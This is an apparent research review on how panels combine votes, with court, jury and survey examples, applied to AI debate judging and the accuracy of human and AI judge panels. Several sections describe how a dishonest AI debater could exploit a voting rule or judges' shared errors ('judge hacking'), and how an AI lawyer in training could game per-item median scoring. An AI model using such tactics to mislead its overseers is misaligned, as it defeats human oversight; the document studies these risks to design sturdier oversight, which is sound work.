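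Suppose a patients' group asks why the panel turned the policy down. Under the conclusion-based rule, it may learn that most judges think the policy saves more lives and most think it is fair, which gives it nothing to dispute. Pettit notes that a conclusion-based verdict depends both on which reasons have majority support and on how much those majorities overlap, and that nobody can argue with an overlap. He says that a group that decides this way is not "conversable", meaning that nobody can hold it to what it has said.

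The judges could each publish their own reasons, as judges on many courts do. Pettit replies that a group outlasts its members and may have too many for people to question one by one. His reply is more convincing for a parliament than for a panel of three or nine, which could easily publish every judge's rulings. But it does apply to a system that uses thousands of panels and treats their rulings as its own.

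He also thinks that voting only on conclusions leaves more room for prejudice and laziness. A judge who dislikes the hospital's management can vote no without having to say what is wrong with the policy. A judge who has found one fault can stop listening, since her verdict is settled. Laziness could be a serious problem in a long debate, and it is easy to test for by asking judges about subclaims that did not affect their verdicts.

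### Agreeing on a verdict without agreeing on why

The opposing view is that a group can often agree on what to do even when it could never agree on the reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it while leaving fundamental principles undecided. He thinks this promotes social stability and lets people with different beliefs show each other respect. In his 1994 lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements matter in democratic discussion too.

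List builds this idea into his "minimal liberal account", under which a group decides only on actions and its members keep their reasons private. His example is a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. Some members value its biodiversity, some its religious significance, and others the money from tourism. A majority rejects each of these reasons, so the premise-based rule would leave the habitat unprotected. Officially declaring the habitat God's creation might also offend atheists who would otherwise gladly protect it.

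The two triage judges who oppose the policy have an agreement of this kind. They agree that the hospital should not adopt it, and a vote on the policy reflects that agreement without making the panel take an official position on what fairness requires. However, the hospital does not learn what to fix. A panel could partly address this by publishing the individual objections without voting on them.

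The premise-based rule does not make all reasons public either. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". Similarly, two judges can both accept the phrase "treats patients fairly" when one means that the sickest patients go first and the other means that everyone has an equal chance. The majority for fairness then agrees only on the wording, and a later panel that relies on the ruling may be relying on a principle that hardly any of the judges accepted.

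A designer who counts votes still has to make moral choices. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views cannot replace moral reasoning about how different values combine, and only moves that reasoning somewhere else, where it is often hidden. In the triage case, some of it has moved into the connection rule, "C if and only if A and B", which rules out any unfair policy, however many lives it would save. A judge who would accept a little unfairness to save many lives cannot express that view by ruling on A and B separately.

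List thinks neither account is right for every decision. He compares three cases in which three people each accept a different one of three reasons, and any one reason would be enough. He would let the legislators protect the habitat. But if three judges each think a defendant committed a different crime, he would not imprison the defendant, because a conviction needs a public justification and the risk of punishing an innocent person should be low. If they each find a different flaw in an earlier trial, he would order a retrial, because refusing a deserved one is the worse mistake. Pettit also accepts a retrial in a similar case, and suggests that the court could revise one of its rulings on the flaws or treat "at least one flaw occurred" as a single question.

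### What it means to exploit a panel when no fact settles the verdict

On a question of fact, a debater exploits a rule if the rule lets it win with a false claim, or defeat a true one, more often than it otherwise could. This definition may not apply to questions of value. Counting every change of mind as exploitation would also be wrong, because arguments are meant to change minds. A definition that experimenters could test must specify what the verdict should be compared with.

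One way to check whether a debater has exploited the panel is to ask the judges, after the vote, whether they accept the verdict. An experimenter would first show each judge the top claim, the connection rule, all the subclaims and the best arguments on both sides. If most judges then rejected the verdict, that would count as exploitation. This test would catch a proponent who wins on each of five groups of patients when no judge thinks the policy is fair. But it is close to taking a conclusion-based vote, so the premise-based rule will tend to do badly on it. On the triage table, the premise-based verdict would fail the test even if neither debater had done anything wrong.

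A test based on Pettit's argument has the opposite bias. The losing side could challenge the verdict using only the panel's majority rulings on subclaims, and the experimenter would count how often the verdict contradicts those rulings. The premise-based rule derives its verdict from the same rulings, so it always passes, even when a debater has talked the judges into every one of them.

It would be fairer to compare each rule's verdicts with and without trained debaters. The experimenter would first find out what judges decide under a given rule after plenty of time with a balanced set of arguments. Similar judges would then hear trained debaters on the same question and vote under the same rule. The further the debaters move the verdict from the first result, the more exploitable the rule is, especially if a debater can do this from either side. This test doesn't assume that either rule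 gives the right answer. However, someone still has to decide what counts as a balanced set of arguments, and if the unhurried judges are evenly divided, there is no stable verdict to compare against.

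## How have courts, juries and test groups handled the paradox?

American appeal courts normally follow the conclusion-based rule and count votes on the outcome of a case, though judges have occasionally set aside their own view of an issue and followed the majority's. Some states require the same jurors to agree on every question, while others accept a large enough majority on each question, even if different jurors make it up each time. In experiments, people tended to prefer whichever method was more favorable to the person being judged.

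### One justice's vote in a murder case

On an American appeal court, each judge votes to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision, and the majority decides the case. The judges also publish opinions on the legal issues, so readers can sometimes see that the outcome conflicts with the majority's view of those issues. Scholars have found only about twenty voting paradoxes in the history of the U.S. Supreme Court. There may be others that nobody can detect, because justices don't have to give a view on every issue.

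In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the outcome depended on one justice's decision to follow the majority on an issue. While Oreste Fulminante was in federal prison, Anthony Sarivola, an inmate and paid FBI informant, offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth about a rumor that he had killed a child. Fulminante confessed to murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter. Arizona convicted him and sentenced him to death, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial without the confession.

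The case raised three questions. Did Sarivola coerce the confession? If a trial court wrongly admits a coerced confession, can the conviction ever stand on the ground that the error was harmless? And was this error harmless? Fulminante should get a new trial if Sarivola coerced the confession and the error either could never count as harmless or was not harmless here. The justices' opinions give these answers:

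| | Coerced confession? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on the justice's own views | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no | no new trial |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no | new trial |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no | no new trial |
| Souter | no | yes | no view given | no | no new trial |
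| Majority | yes, 5 to 4 | yes, 5 to 4 | no, 5 to 3 | no, 5 to 4 | new trial, 5 to 4 |

The majority's answers to the three questions require a new trial, but only four justices held views that called for one. Kennedy supplied the fifth vote. He thought that Sarivola had not coerced the confession, but he accepted the majority's ruling that it was coerced, "in the interests of providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court in a capital case. If Kennedy had voted on the outcome according to his own views, the Court would have reversed the order for a new trial, even though majorities had found that the confession was coerced and that using it was not harmless.

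The Court counted votes on the outcome and still reached the premise-based result. Scalia could have deferred in the same way, since he agreed with the majority about coercion but not about harm, but he voted according to his own views. White and the three justices who joined him deferred on a smaller point. They thought such an error could never be harmless, but after losing that vote they still ruled on whether this one was. Without their votes, the third question would have had no majority.

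The votes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Company* (1989) followed a similar pattern, but the ruling was less clear. The justices had to decide whether a federal law allowed a company to sue a state for damages in federal court, and whether Congress had the power to allow it. Five justices answered yes to each question, but only four answered yes to both. Scalia thought the law allowed the suit but Congress lacked the power to allow it. White took the opposite view on both questions but still voted to let the suit go ahead, which gave the company its fifth vote.

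White also disagreed with the other four justices' reasons for thinking that Congress had the power. The outcome followed from the majority's answers, but no majority agreed on why the second answer was right. According to the encyclopedia entry *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co*, commentators were disappointed that the Court had not permanently settled whether Congress had the power. A judge who defers on an issue can make the outcome match the rulings, but the majority may still disagree about the reasons for them.

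### Who should choose the method?

David Post and Steven Salop argued in 1992 that courts should vote issue by issue. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, Post recalls that they called the problem the Tidewater paradox, after a Supreme Court case from the 1940s. There, five of nine justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue citizens of other states in federal court. Two of the five relied on one constitutional argument and three on another, and each group rejected the other's. The law survived even though a majority of the court rejected each argument for it, as in Pettit's time-clock example.

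A lower court that has to apply such a decision learns who won but not which principle to follow. Avoiding this problem is the main reason for an appeal court to use issue voting, since its rulings on issues affect many people besides the parties. This reason is much weaker for a debate panel unless people reuse its rulings.

Defenders of outcome voting think that judges should vote for the result they believe the law requires. The law professor John M. Rogers criticized White for voting to affirm a decision in *Union Gas* after arguing at length that it was wrong. Issue voting also requires someone to decide what counts as a separate issue. The last two questions in *Fulminante* could be combined into the single question of whether a coerced confession would require a new trial in this case. White's group and Kennedy would have formed a majority for "yes", so the result would have been the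 same. But dividing the issues differently can reverse a premise-based verdict, as in the example of the five groups of patients.

Kornhauser and Sager argued in their 1993 article that neither method is always better, and that judges who notice a conflict should discuss it openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would consider whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. They would also consider how the decision would affect lower courts and the court's own work.

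The metavote has the same weakness as a vote on how to divide a claim, because judges who know which verdict each method gives can vote for the method that gives the verdict they want. The five justices in *Fulminante* whose own views were against a new trial could have done this. Kennedy's vote is evidence that judges don't always do so, since he deliberately helped produce an outcome that his own reasoning opposed. But he was an experienced judge who cared about how another court would read the decision. A designer can't assume that a debate panel will be equally restrained, especially if the debaters can argue about the method.

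The law professor Jonathan Nash proposed in 2003 that the method depend on the type of case. This suits debate better than a metavote, because the designer can set the rule before anyone knows how the judges will vote. The designer could, for example, use one rule for verdicts that become precedents and another for verdicts that affect only one decision. The debaters would then have a reason to dispute their case's type, so someone else would have to classify it.

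### Strategic judges and strategic litigants

Kennedy's vote also raises the question of whether a judge should decide as she would if she sat alone. Kornhauser argues in *Deciding Together* that the usual answer, yes, confuses a court's aims with those of its members. Even if the court's job is to reach correct decisions, it doesn't follow that each judge should vote for the decision she considers correct. De Clippel and Eliaz's judges, for example, share a goal and adjust their votes to reach it.

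Outcome voting does not guarantee sincere votes when a court also writes rules for later cases. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts* (Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, 2021) models such courts. In the model, the middle judge's vote decides who wins, but she and others may vote insincerely, particularly in extreme cases. A judge can gain by joining a majority she disagrees with, because she then has a say in its opinion, and this makes the court look less divided than it is.

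This is a gap in the conclusion-based rule's protection. Dietrich and List's guarantee covers judges who care about the panel's verdict, but in Parameswaran and colleagues' model a vote also affects the reasons given for it. If the majority on a debate panel writes an explanation that later panels must follow, a judge may support a verdict she thinks is wrong in order to influence that explanation. Judges who only vote have no such motive.

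Lawyers can adapt to either method. Under outcome voting, a lawyer who needs only one of several arguments to succeed has a reason to raise many, because she can win even if each judge on her side accepts a different argument. Under issue voting, lawyers have the same reason as debaters to dispute how the court divides the case into issues.

Courts have two defenses that debate protocols often lack. First, judges ultimately decide which questions they answer, whereas in a recursive debate the proponent proposes the subclaims. Second, people can normally sue only over their own injuries, which makes it harder for an interest group to choose the order in which courts settle connected questions. AI debaters who can start a debate on any claim don't face this obstacle.

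### Must the same jurors agree on everything?

Many American states let civil juries reach a verdict without unanimity, typically if three-quarters or five-sixths of the jurors agree. Judges often ask these juries to answer separate questions, such as whether a doctor was negligent and whether the negligence caused the injury. Different jurors may then dissent on different questions.

In *Hild v. Samaritan Health Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court of Ohio decided 5 to 2 that the same jurors must agree on every element of negligence. A patient had died after emergency surgery, and his estate blamed the nurse who gave the anesthetic. Six of the eight jurors, the minimum required, found the nurse negligent. Only those six could then vote on whether her negligence had caused the death, and they found that it had not. An appeals court had ordered a new trial on causation, reasoning that the estate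 had a right to a full jury on each question.

The Supreme Court of Ohio restored the verdict for the hospital. It reasoned that breach of duty and causation are parts of a single finding of liability, so it would be illogical for a juror who saw no breach to vote on what the breach had caused. Such jurors can still join the discussion. The two dissenting judges thought the questions were separate and that all eight jurors should have answered both.

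The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania supported the opposite rule in *Fritz v. Wright* (2006). Gordon Fritz injured his shoulder in a fall on a driveway and sued over the driveway's design and maintenance. Ten of the twelve jurors had to agree. All twelve found the defendants negligent. Jurors 4 and 8 thought that Fritz's own carelessness had been a substantial cause of his injury, and jurors 4 and 9 put his losses at $6,300 instead of $51,300. Each answer therefore had at least ten votes, but only nine jurors agreed with every answer.

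The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the award. It reasoned that if dissenters lost their vote on later questions, the ten remaining jurors would all have to agree, even though the state had amended its constitution to allow non-unanimous verdicts. The dissenters would also have less influence on the discussion, which would weaken the right to a jury of twelve. The court added that if the jury had announced only the $51,300 award, nobody would have known about the disagreements.

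That last argument does not account for juror 8, who accepted the figure of $51,300 but thought Fritz was partly to blame. On that view, Fritz should have received less. Like Kennedy, juror 8 helped produce an outcome that did not follow from the juror's own answers.

In 1982, the Supreme Court of California defended this kind of vote in *Juarez v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*. One juror had found that an injured worker was not negligent, but later voted to assign him 25% of the blame. Another had cleared the company that supplied the machine, but voted to assign it 45%. The court reasoned that jurors who lose one vote can accept the result and answer the next question on that basis. A dissenting judge replied that a juror cannot reasonably hold a party responsible for harm after finding that it did nothing wrong.

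Trial courts now tell jurors which rule to follow. The New Jersey Courts let any five of six jurors decide each question, and tell jurors who are outvoted on one question to keep deliberating fairly on the rest. The Michigan Courts require the same jurors to agree on both liability and damages.

### How much agreement each rule requires

If any sufficient majority can settle each question, a plaintiff may win with few jurors who accept the whole case. On a jury of twelve that needs ten votes, each question can have two dissenters. If the dissenters are different each time, two questions leave eight jurors who agree on both, and six questions may leave none. The table gives the smallest possible number of jurors who accept everything, with a debate panel of nine for comparison:

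| Votes needed on each question | Two questions | Three questions | Four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is the premise-based rule with a higher threshold. One changed vote can be enough to make its result differ from that of a vote on the whole case. In an example from the Daily Journal's *The special verdict paradox, part II*, nine of twelve jurors accept one element of a claim. Eight of those nine also accept another element, as does one juror who rejected the first. Both elements have nine votes, but only eight jurors think the plaintiff should win.

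If the same jurors must agree throughout, the plaintiff needs ten jurors out of twelve who accept every element, or nine or six under the other thresholds. This is the conclusion-based rule's test for accepting a conjunctive claim, again with a higher threshold. But the same-juror rule and the conclusion-based rule treat the defendant differently. If two of eight jurors find no negligence, four find negligence that caused no harm, and two find negligence that caused harm, then six think the defendant should win, which would be enough in a vote on the whole case. Under Ohio's procedure, negligence passes 6 to 2, and the six who found it then split 4 to 2 against causation. No answer on causation has six votes, so the jury is deadlocked.

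A similar problem reached the Supreme Court of California in *Resch v. Volkswagen of America, Inc.* (1984). Nine of twelve jurors found a manufacturing defect in a car, and ten found that the defect had not been a substantial cause of the plaintiff's injuries. Only seven gave both answers, because the other three who found no causal link had also found no defect. The plaintiff asked for a mistrial because no group of nine jurors had agreed on both points. But ten jurors had rejected a necessary part of her claim, and the court let the verdict for Volkswagen stand.

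The Supreme Court of California also noted that requiring identical jurors is harder on the side that has to win every issue. A plaintiff who had to prove negligence and also defeat the charge of contributory negligence needed the same nine jurors on both. The defendant could win with any nine jurors on contributory negligence alone. In debate, the same imbalance favors the opponent of a conjunctive claim.

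### A same-judge rule for debate panels

A debate panel could use Ohio's procedure by having each judge stop voting once she rejects a necessary subclaim. On the triage panel, judge 3 would drop out after rejecting the claim about lives, and judge 2 after rejecting the claim about fairness. Only judge 1 would be left, so the policy would fail. The panel would reach the conclusion-based verdict without judging the policy as a whole, and with five rulings instead of six. It would skip more rulings in a debate with many leaves, because it could stop once fewer than half its judges were left.

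The designer would have to make one change, letting the opponent win whenever the judges who accept every subclaim fall short of a majority. This prevents deadlock and makes the procedure identical to the conclusion-based rule for conjunctive claims.

The panel's record would still depend on the order of the questions. If the triage panel starts with lives, the fairness subclaim fails because judge 3 no longer has a vote on it, and if it starts with fairness, the lives subclaim fails. Each subclaim has majority support on the full panel, so nobody should reuse its failure as a finding. Judges who have dropped out may also stop paying attention, as Pennsylvania's court feared.

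Jury thresholds would increase the opponent's advantage. If acceptance takes ten of twelve votes, the opponent wins under the same-judge rule by giving any three judges one doubt each. Courts that accept any sufficient majority instead do so mostly to reduce mistrials and delay, and those reasons do not apply to a panel that can decide by simple majority.

### Which method people choose

Bonnefon reported the first experiment on this question in 2007, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* He showed 1,092 people the votes of a seven-member committee on whether an employee had the right profile for a new position. In one version, the employee had to be young and speak three languages. Four members thought she was young and four thought she spoke three languages, but only two thought she met both conditions. Participants read about both ways of counting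 and rated which they agreed with more.

Bonnefon varied two features of the story. The position was either one that everybody wanted or one that nobody wanted, and the two conditions were either easy to combine or, like youth and long management experience, hard to combine. These are the shares who preferred to vote on each condition separately:

| | Conditions easy to combine | Conditions hard to combine |
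|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants the position | 35% | 42% |
| Everybody wants the position | 50% | 52% |

Voting on each condition gives the employee the position, and people favored it more when the position was a reward, which Bonnefon interprets as leniency. Most participants found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and their simplicity ratings accounted for about 16% of the variation in their preferences, compared with only 1.5% for the type of position and 0.5% for how well the conditions fitted together.

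In the smallest of these effects, people were more willing to vote on the conditions separately when few candidates could meet both. This is a little worrying for debate, because when few claims are true, a panel has more reason to guard against accepting false ones, and the premise-based rule accepts false conjunctive claims more often. Bonnefon suggests that people settle for a candidate who satisfies a majority on each point because they doubt that a better one exists. A debate panel that can reject a claim should not settle for it in this way.

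Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch methods when the wording changed. In the first of two experiments, 260 people saw seven experts' votes on whether an employee was competent and motivated. Again, each quality had four votes, but only two experts voted for both. After two unrelated tasks, participants saw the same table with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" replacing "competent" and "motivated". With the favorable wording, 61% followed the majority on each quality and concluded that the employee was competent and motivated. Only 45% followed those majorities when they led to the conclusion that he was incompetent and unmotivated.

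The second experiment used a disjunctive claim and 244 new participants. Most of the experts thought the employee had at least one of the two qualities, but neither quality had a majority. In the favorable version, 57% of participants followed the vote on the whole claim, and 44% did in the unfavorable one. People moved toward separate votes in the first experiment and toward a single vote in the second, and both shifts helped the employee. Everyone saw the favorable wording first, which might have affected the size of the shift, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

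These participants were looking at other people's votes in a short questionnaire. They had heard no arguments and had nothing at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to what debate judges would choose. The change in wording is more relevant, because if a panel picks its method after the votes are in, a debater could try to influence that choice by describing the policy as a benefit or a harm to patients. Fixing the method in advance prevents this, though wording could still affect the judges' rulings on the subclaims.

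How a group discusses a question may matter as well as how it votes. Bonnefon describes earlier research by Hastie and colleagues, which found that juries that worked through the evidence before discussing a verdict were more thorough and more satisfied than juries that started from the verdict. In an experiment by Kameda, people who disagreed with their group's decision accepted it more readily, and changed their own opinions more, if the group had discussed the elements of the question separately. Discussing subclaims separately could therefore make a debate panel's verdicts more acceptable to outvoted judges. It could also help a debater who has misled the majority, because the remaining judges would be easier to win over.

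Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, studied a situation closer to debate, in which arguments defeat one another. In their example, a witness says he saw a suspect near the scene of a crime. One objection is that it was too dark to recognize anyone, and the reply is that the area was well lit. Anyone who accepts that it was too dark has to reject the witness's evidence. On a committee of ten, six members think it was too dark and four think it was well lit.

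Awad and colleagues compared two principles for combining such views. Under the first, the group adopts the most common view of each argument, so this committee rejects the witness's evidence. Under the second, the group accepts or rejects an argument only if no member holds the opposite view, so the committee stays undecided. Every member can defend the second principle's decisions in public. The researchers expected this principle to be more popular when members would share the blame for a mistake, when a decision could harm someone, and when the minority was four people in ten rather than one.

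In randomized experiments, people generally preferred the first principle, though not under all conditions. This mildly supports letting a majority of debate judges decide rather than requiring near-unanimity, which risks deadlock. It does not favor the premise-based or the conclusion-based rule, because in this example the judges vote 6 to 4 against the witness whether they vote on the witness's evidence or on the arguments about the lighting.

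## What do experiments with panels of debate judges show?

In the main experiment on debate panels, small groups of people voted much more accurately after reading an AI debate, while panels of AI judges gained little or nothing. Other studies suggest that adding AI judges helps so little because they tend to make the same mistakes. None of the experiments described here recorded a panel's votes on both the subclaims and the top claim of a debate, so they cannot show how often the premise-based and conclusion-based rules conflict. They do test whether judges err independently and whether each judge's rulings are consistent with one another, both of which the comparison of the rules assumes.

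### People who vote after reading a debate

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One pair was about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, each defending its assigned statement. The study included 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges.

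About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the basic experiment, where each person judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other participants questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one answer. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

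The researchers did not convene new panels to study voting. They took people who had already read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and counted their answers:

| | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by each person's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the plain majority in 45, which is weak evidence for weighting votes.

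Most of the improvement came from the debate, and voting added the rest. The 216 people in these groups became 13 percentage points more accurate as individuals, while their majority verdicts became 19.4 points more accurate. Condorcet's theorem predicts a gain of about this size, because when three independent judges are each right roughly half the time, one extra point of individual accuracy adds about one and a half points to the majority's. The participants' errors may therefore have been close to independent, though 72 groups are too few to establish this.

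Debate only partly corrected panels that started out wrong. When most members held the false general belief, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% afterward. In the other groups, the majority was right 66.7% of the time before and 83.3% afterward.

Discussion did not help either. In a separate experiment, groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Letting judges confer before they vote may therefore make a panel more confident without making it more accurate.

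### Panels of AI judges

AI judges already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues told them what to believe. Each judge's instructions gave it either the true or the false general belief about the subject. In most panels all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the true belief led or trailed by a single judge. After the debate, majority votes were correct this often:

| Size of panel | Most judges given the true belief | Most judges given the false belief | All panels |
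|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.5% | 12.1% | 53.8% |
| 7 | 91.9% | 20.7% | 56.3% |

The two kinds of panel differ only in what one judge was told to believe, yet accuracy falls from 95.5% to 12.1% on a panel of three. Anyone who could choose that judge could therefore largely decide the outcome without winning the argument. The debate barely changed these results, and neither larger panels nor weighted votes reliably improved them. The judges may have kept their views partly because they were following instructions, which asked them to argue from a given perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

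On panels of three copies, discussion with required consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outnumbered judges changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. When copies could discuss without having to agree, outnumbered judges gave way more often if they were right (25.8%) than if they were wrong (17.7%).

Mixed panels, which combined several models and gave each judge a different demographic persona, did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority now changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The experiment varied the models and personas together, so it can't show which helped. It also didn't test voting on mixed panels, which is probably what a designer would most like to know.

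When the researchers left out the instructed beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but made three small open models less accurate. Two of those three strongly favored whichever argument they read first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Adding copies of Llama to a panel would not remove this bias, but showing half of them the arguments in reverse order might. Debate may also be of little help to a judge who knows as much as the debaters. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

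All these figures are averages over a fixed list of statements. The debaters could not choose what to defend, and nobody had trained them to beat these judges. The figures therefore don't show how a panel would perform against a debater who seeks out its errors. According to Carro and colleagues, who set out to test it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win a recursive debate, and that a diverse jury may reduce this danger. The relevant measure is then the jury's worst performance on any claim the debater can steer toward, because a panel that is right on 95% of a fixed list offers little protection against a debater who can find the other 5%.

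Voudouris and co-authors also predicted that if most of a jury shares a bias, a majority vote will preserve it and adding jurors will not help. The results from panels of copies matched this prediction, though the researchers had planted the bias themselves. Studies of AI judges outside debate show how much error different models share when no one has planted a bias.

### How many independent votes does an AI panel have?

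A panel of nine AI judges can provide about as much information as two independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 language problems, most of which asked whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labeled each problem, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

The measure comes from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. On the first set of problems the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that average correlation would count as fewer than 2.6.

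Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on that set, but the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely ahead of the best single model at 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best model beat the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 problems, while fewer than one such problem would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

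Some of these shared errors may be shared disagreements with people, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most people chose. The distinction matters little for a debate panel meant to stand in for human judges. On a question like the fairness of a triage policy, nine models could agree with one another and still rule differently from most people.

Asking one model several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on a difficult test, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

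Kenton and colleagues, for example, had their judge vote eight times on each exchange. If those votes were as correlated as the ones Yang and colleagues measured, they would have been equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent votes. Repeated votes can still help set a graded reward, but they don't protect against an argument that the judge model reliably gets wrong.

Stronger judges have not solved the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialized judging model called Jev was confident and wrong. The median verdict of three higher-tier language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. None of the juries the paper tested reliably beat the best single judge. The official answer may be mistaken in a few cases, given how many models rejected it, but that is unlikely to explain all 82.

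### What shared errors do to each rule

The advantage of each rule against a dishonest debater depends on judges who react differently to the same argument. Take the earlier example in which the opponent has one misleading argument against each condition of the triage policy, each with a 30% chance of convincing any given judge, but with nine judges who start by accepting both conditions. In a second case, the nine judges start by rejecting both conditions, and the proponent has one such argument for each. If the two arguments succeed or fail independently of each other, the debaters' chances of winning are:

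| | Opponent, premise-based | Opponent, conclusion-based | Proponent, premise-based | Proponent, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges react independently | 19% | 52% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Judges all react alike | 51% | 51% | 9% | 9% |

When all nine judges react alike, the panel acts as one judge. Under both rules, the opponent then wins if either argument works, and the proponent wins if both do. The premise-based rule no longer protects against the opponent, and the conclusion-based rule loses its extra protection against the proponent. Real AI panels fall somewhere between the two rows.

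Shared errors also make vote counts misleading. Under the premise-based rule, an opponent may have to change four votes on one subclaim, as on the earlier panel of nine. This is easier than it sounds when the judges are nearly copies, because an argument that changes one vote on fairness will probably change several on that subclaim.

The rules would rarely conflict on a panel like this, because they conflict only when judges doubt different subclaims. A designer who sees few conflicts should therefore check how often the judges disagree at all before being reassured.

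Kohli and Yang and colleagues measured the correlations they report on fixed questions, with no debater trying to mislead anyone. Training debaters could raise these correlations, because arguments that sway most of a panel win more often than arguments that sway a single judge. To measure this effect, an experimenter would have to record how each judge's ruling on each subclaim changes after each argument.

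### Panels that score item by item

AI evaluators already divide large judgments into small ones and give them to panels. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an AI lawyer interviews a simulated client and writes a legal memo, using disputes from 461 Chinese and American court cases. Legal experts wrote more than 6,700 items to check, such as whether the lawyer asked a necessary follow-up question or the memo dealt with a particular legal issue. Three AI judges from different companies do the scoring, and the benchmark takes the median. If one judge is from the same company as the AI lawyer, the benchmark excludes it and averages the other two scores.

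The median of three yes-or-no rulings is the majority ruling. Benchmarks of this kind therefore face a version of the choice between the two rules, because they can take the median before or after adding up the items. Suppose a memo should satisfy three items, and each of three judges thinks it fails a different one. Each judge gives it two points out of three, so the median total is two. But each item passes 2 to 1, so taking the median item by item gives the memo all three points, which no judge thinks it deserves.

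The difference is only one point if the final score is a sum. If a memo must satisfy every item to pass, the difference becomes the discursive dilemma, and an AI lawyer in training would have a reason to write memos in which different judges notice different faults. Others can check for this if evaluators publish each judge's ruling on each item. These rulings could also give an easy first estimate of how often AI judges produce the awkward profile when no debater is trying to bring it about.

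### Judges whose own rulings do not fit together

The theorems about judgment aggregation assume that each judge is consistent and that only the panel can contradict itself. But before any debate, the people in Carro and colleagues' study gave a specific answer that matched their general belief only about two-thirds of the time. For example, someone could say that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, but also accept that the United States had constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights.

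AI judges can also fail to act on what they recognize. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models a factual claim and evidence that people had already collected. The models could rule that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

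That panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Xu notes that a majority can outvote a judge who correctly reports a conflict. If two judges answer "refutes" and the third answers "conflicting", the panel's verdict is "refutes", which hides the fact that one judge saw evidence on both sides. A debate panel that announces only its majority verdict would also hide such a dissent, which could be the only sign that a debater has misled most of the judges.

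The mistake is common among newer models too. Four models tested individually gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims, even though the instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail and included three examples. With neutral instructions, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu could not independently confirm.

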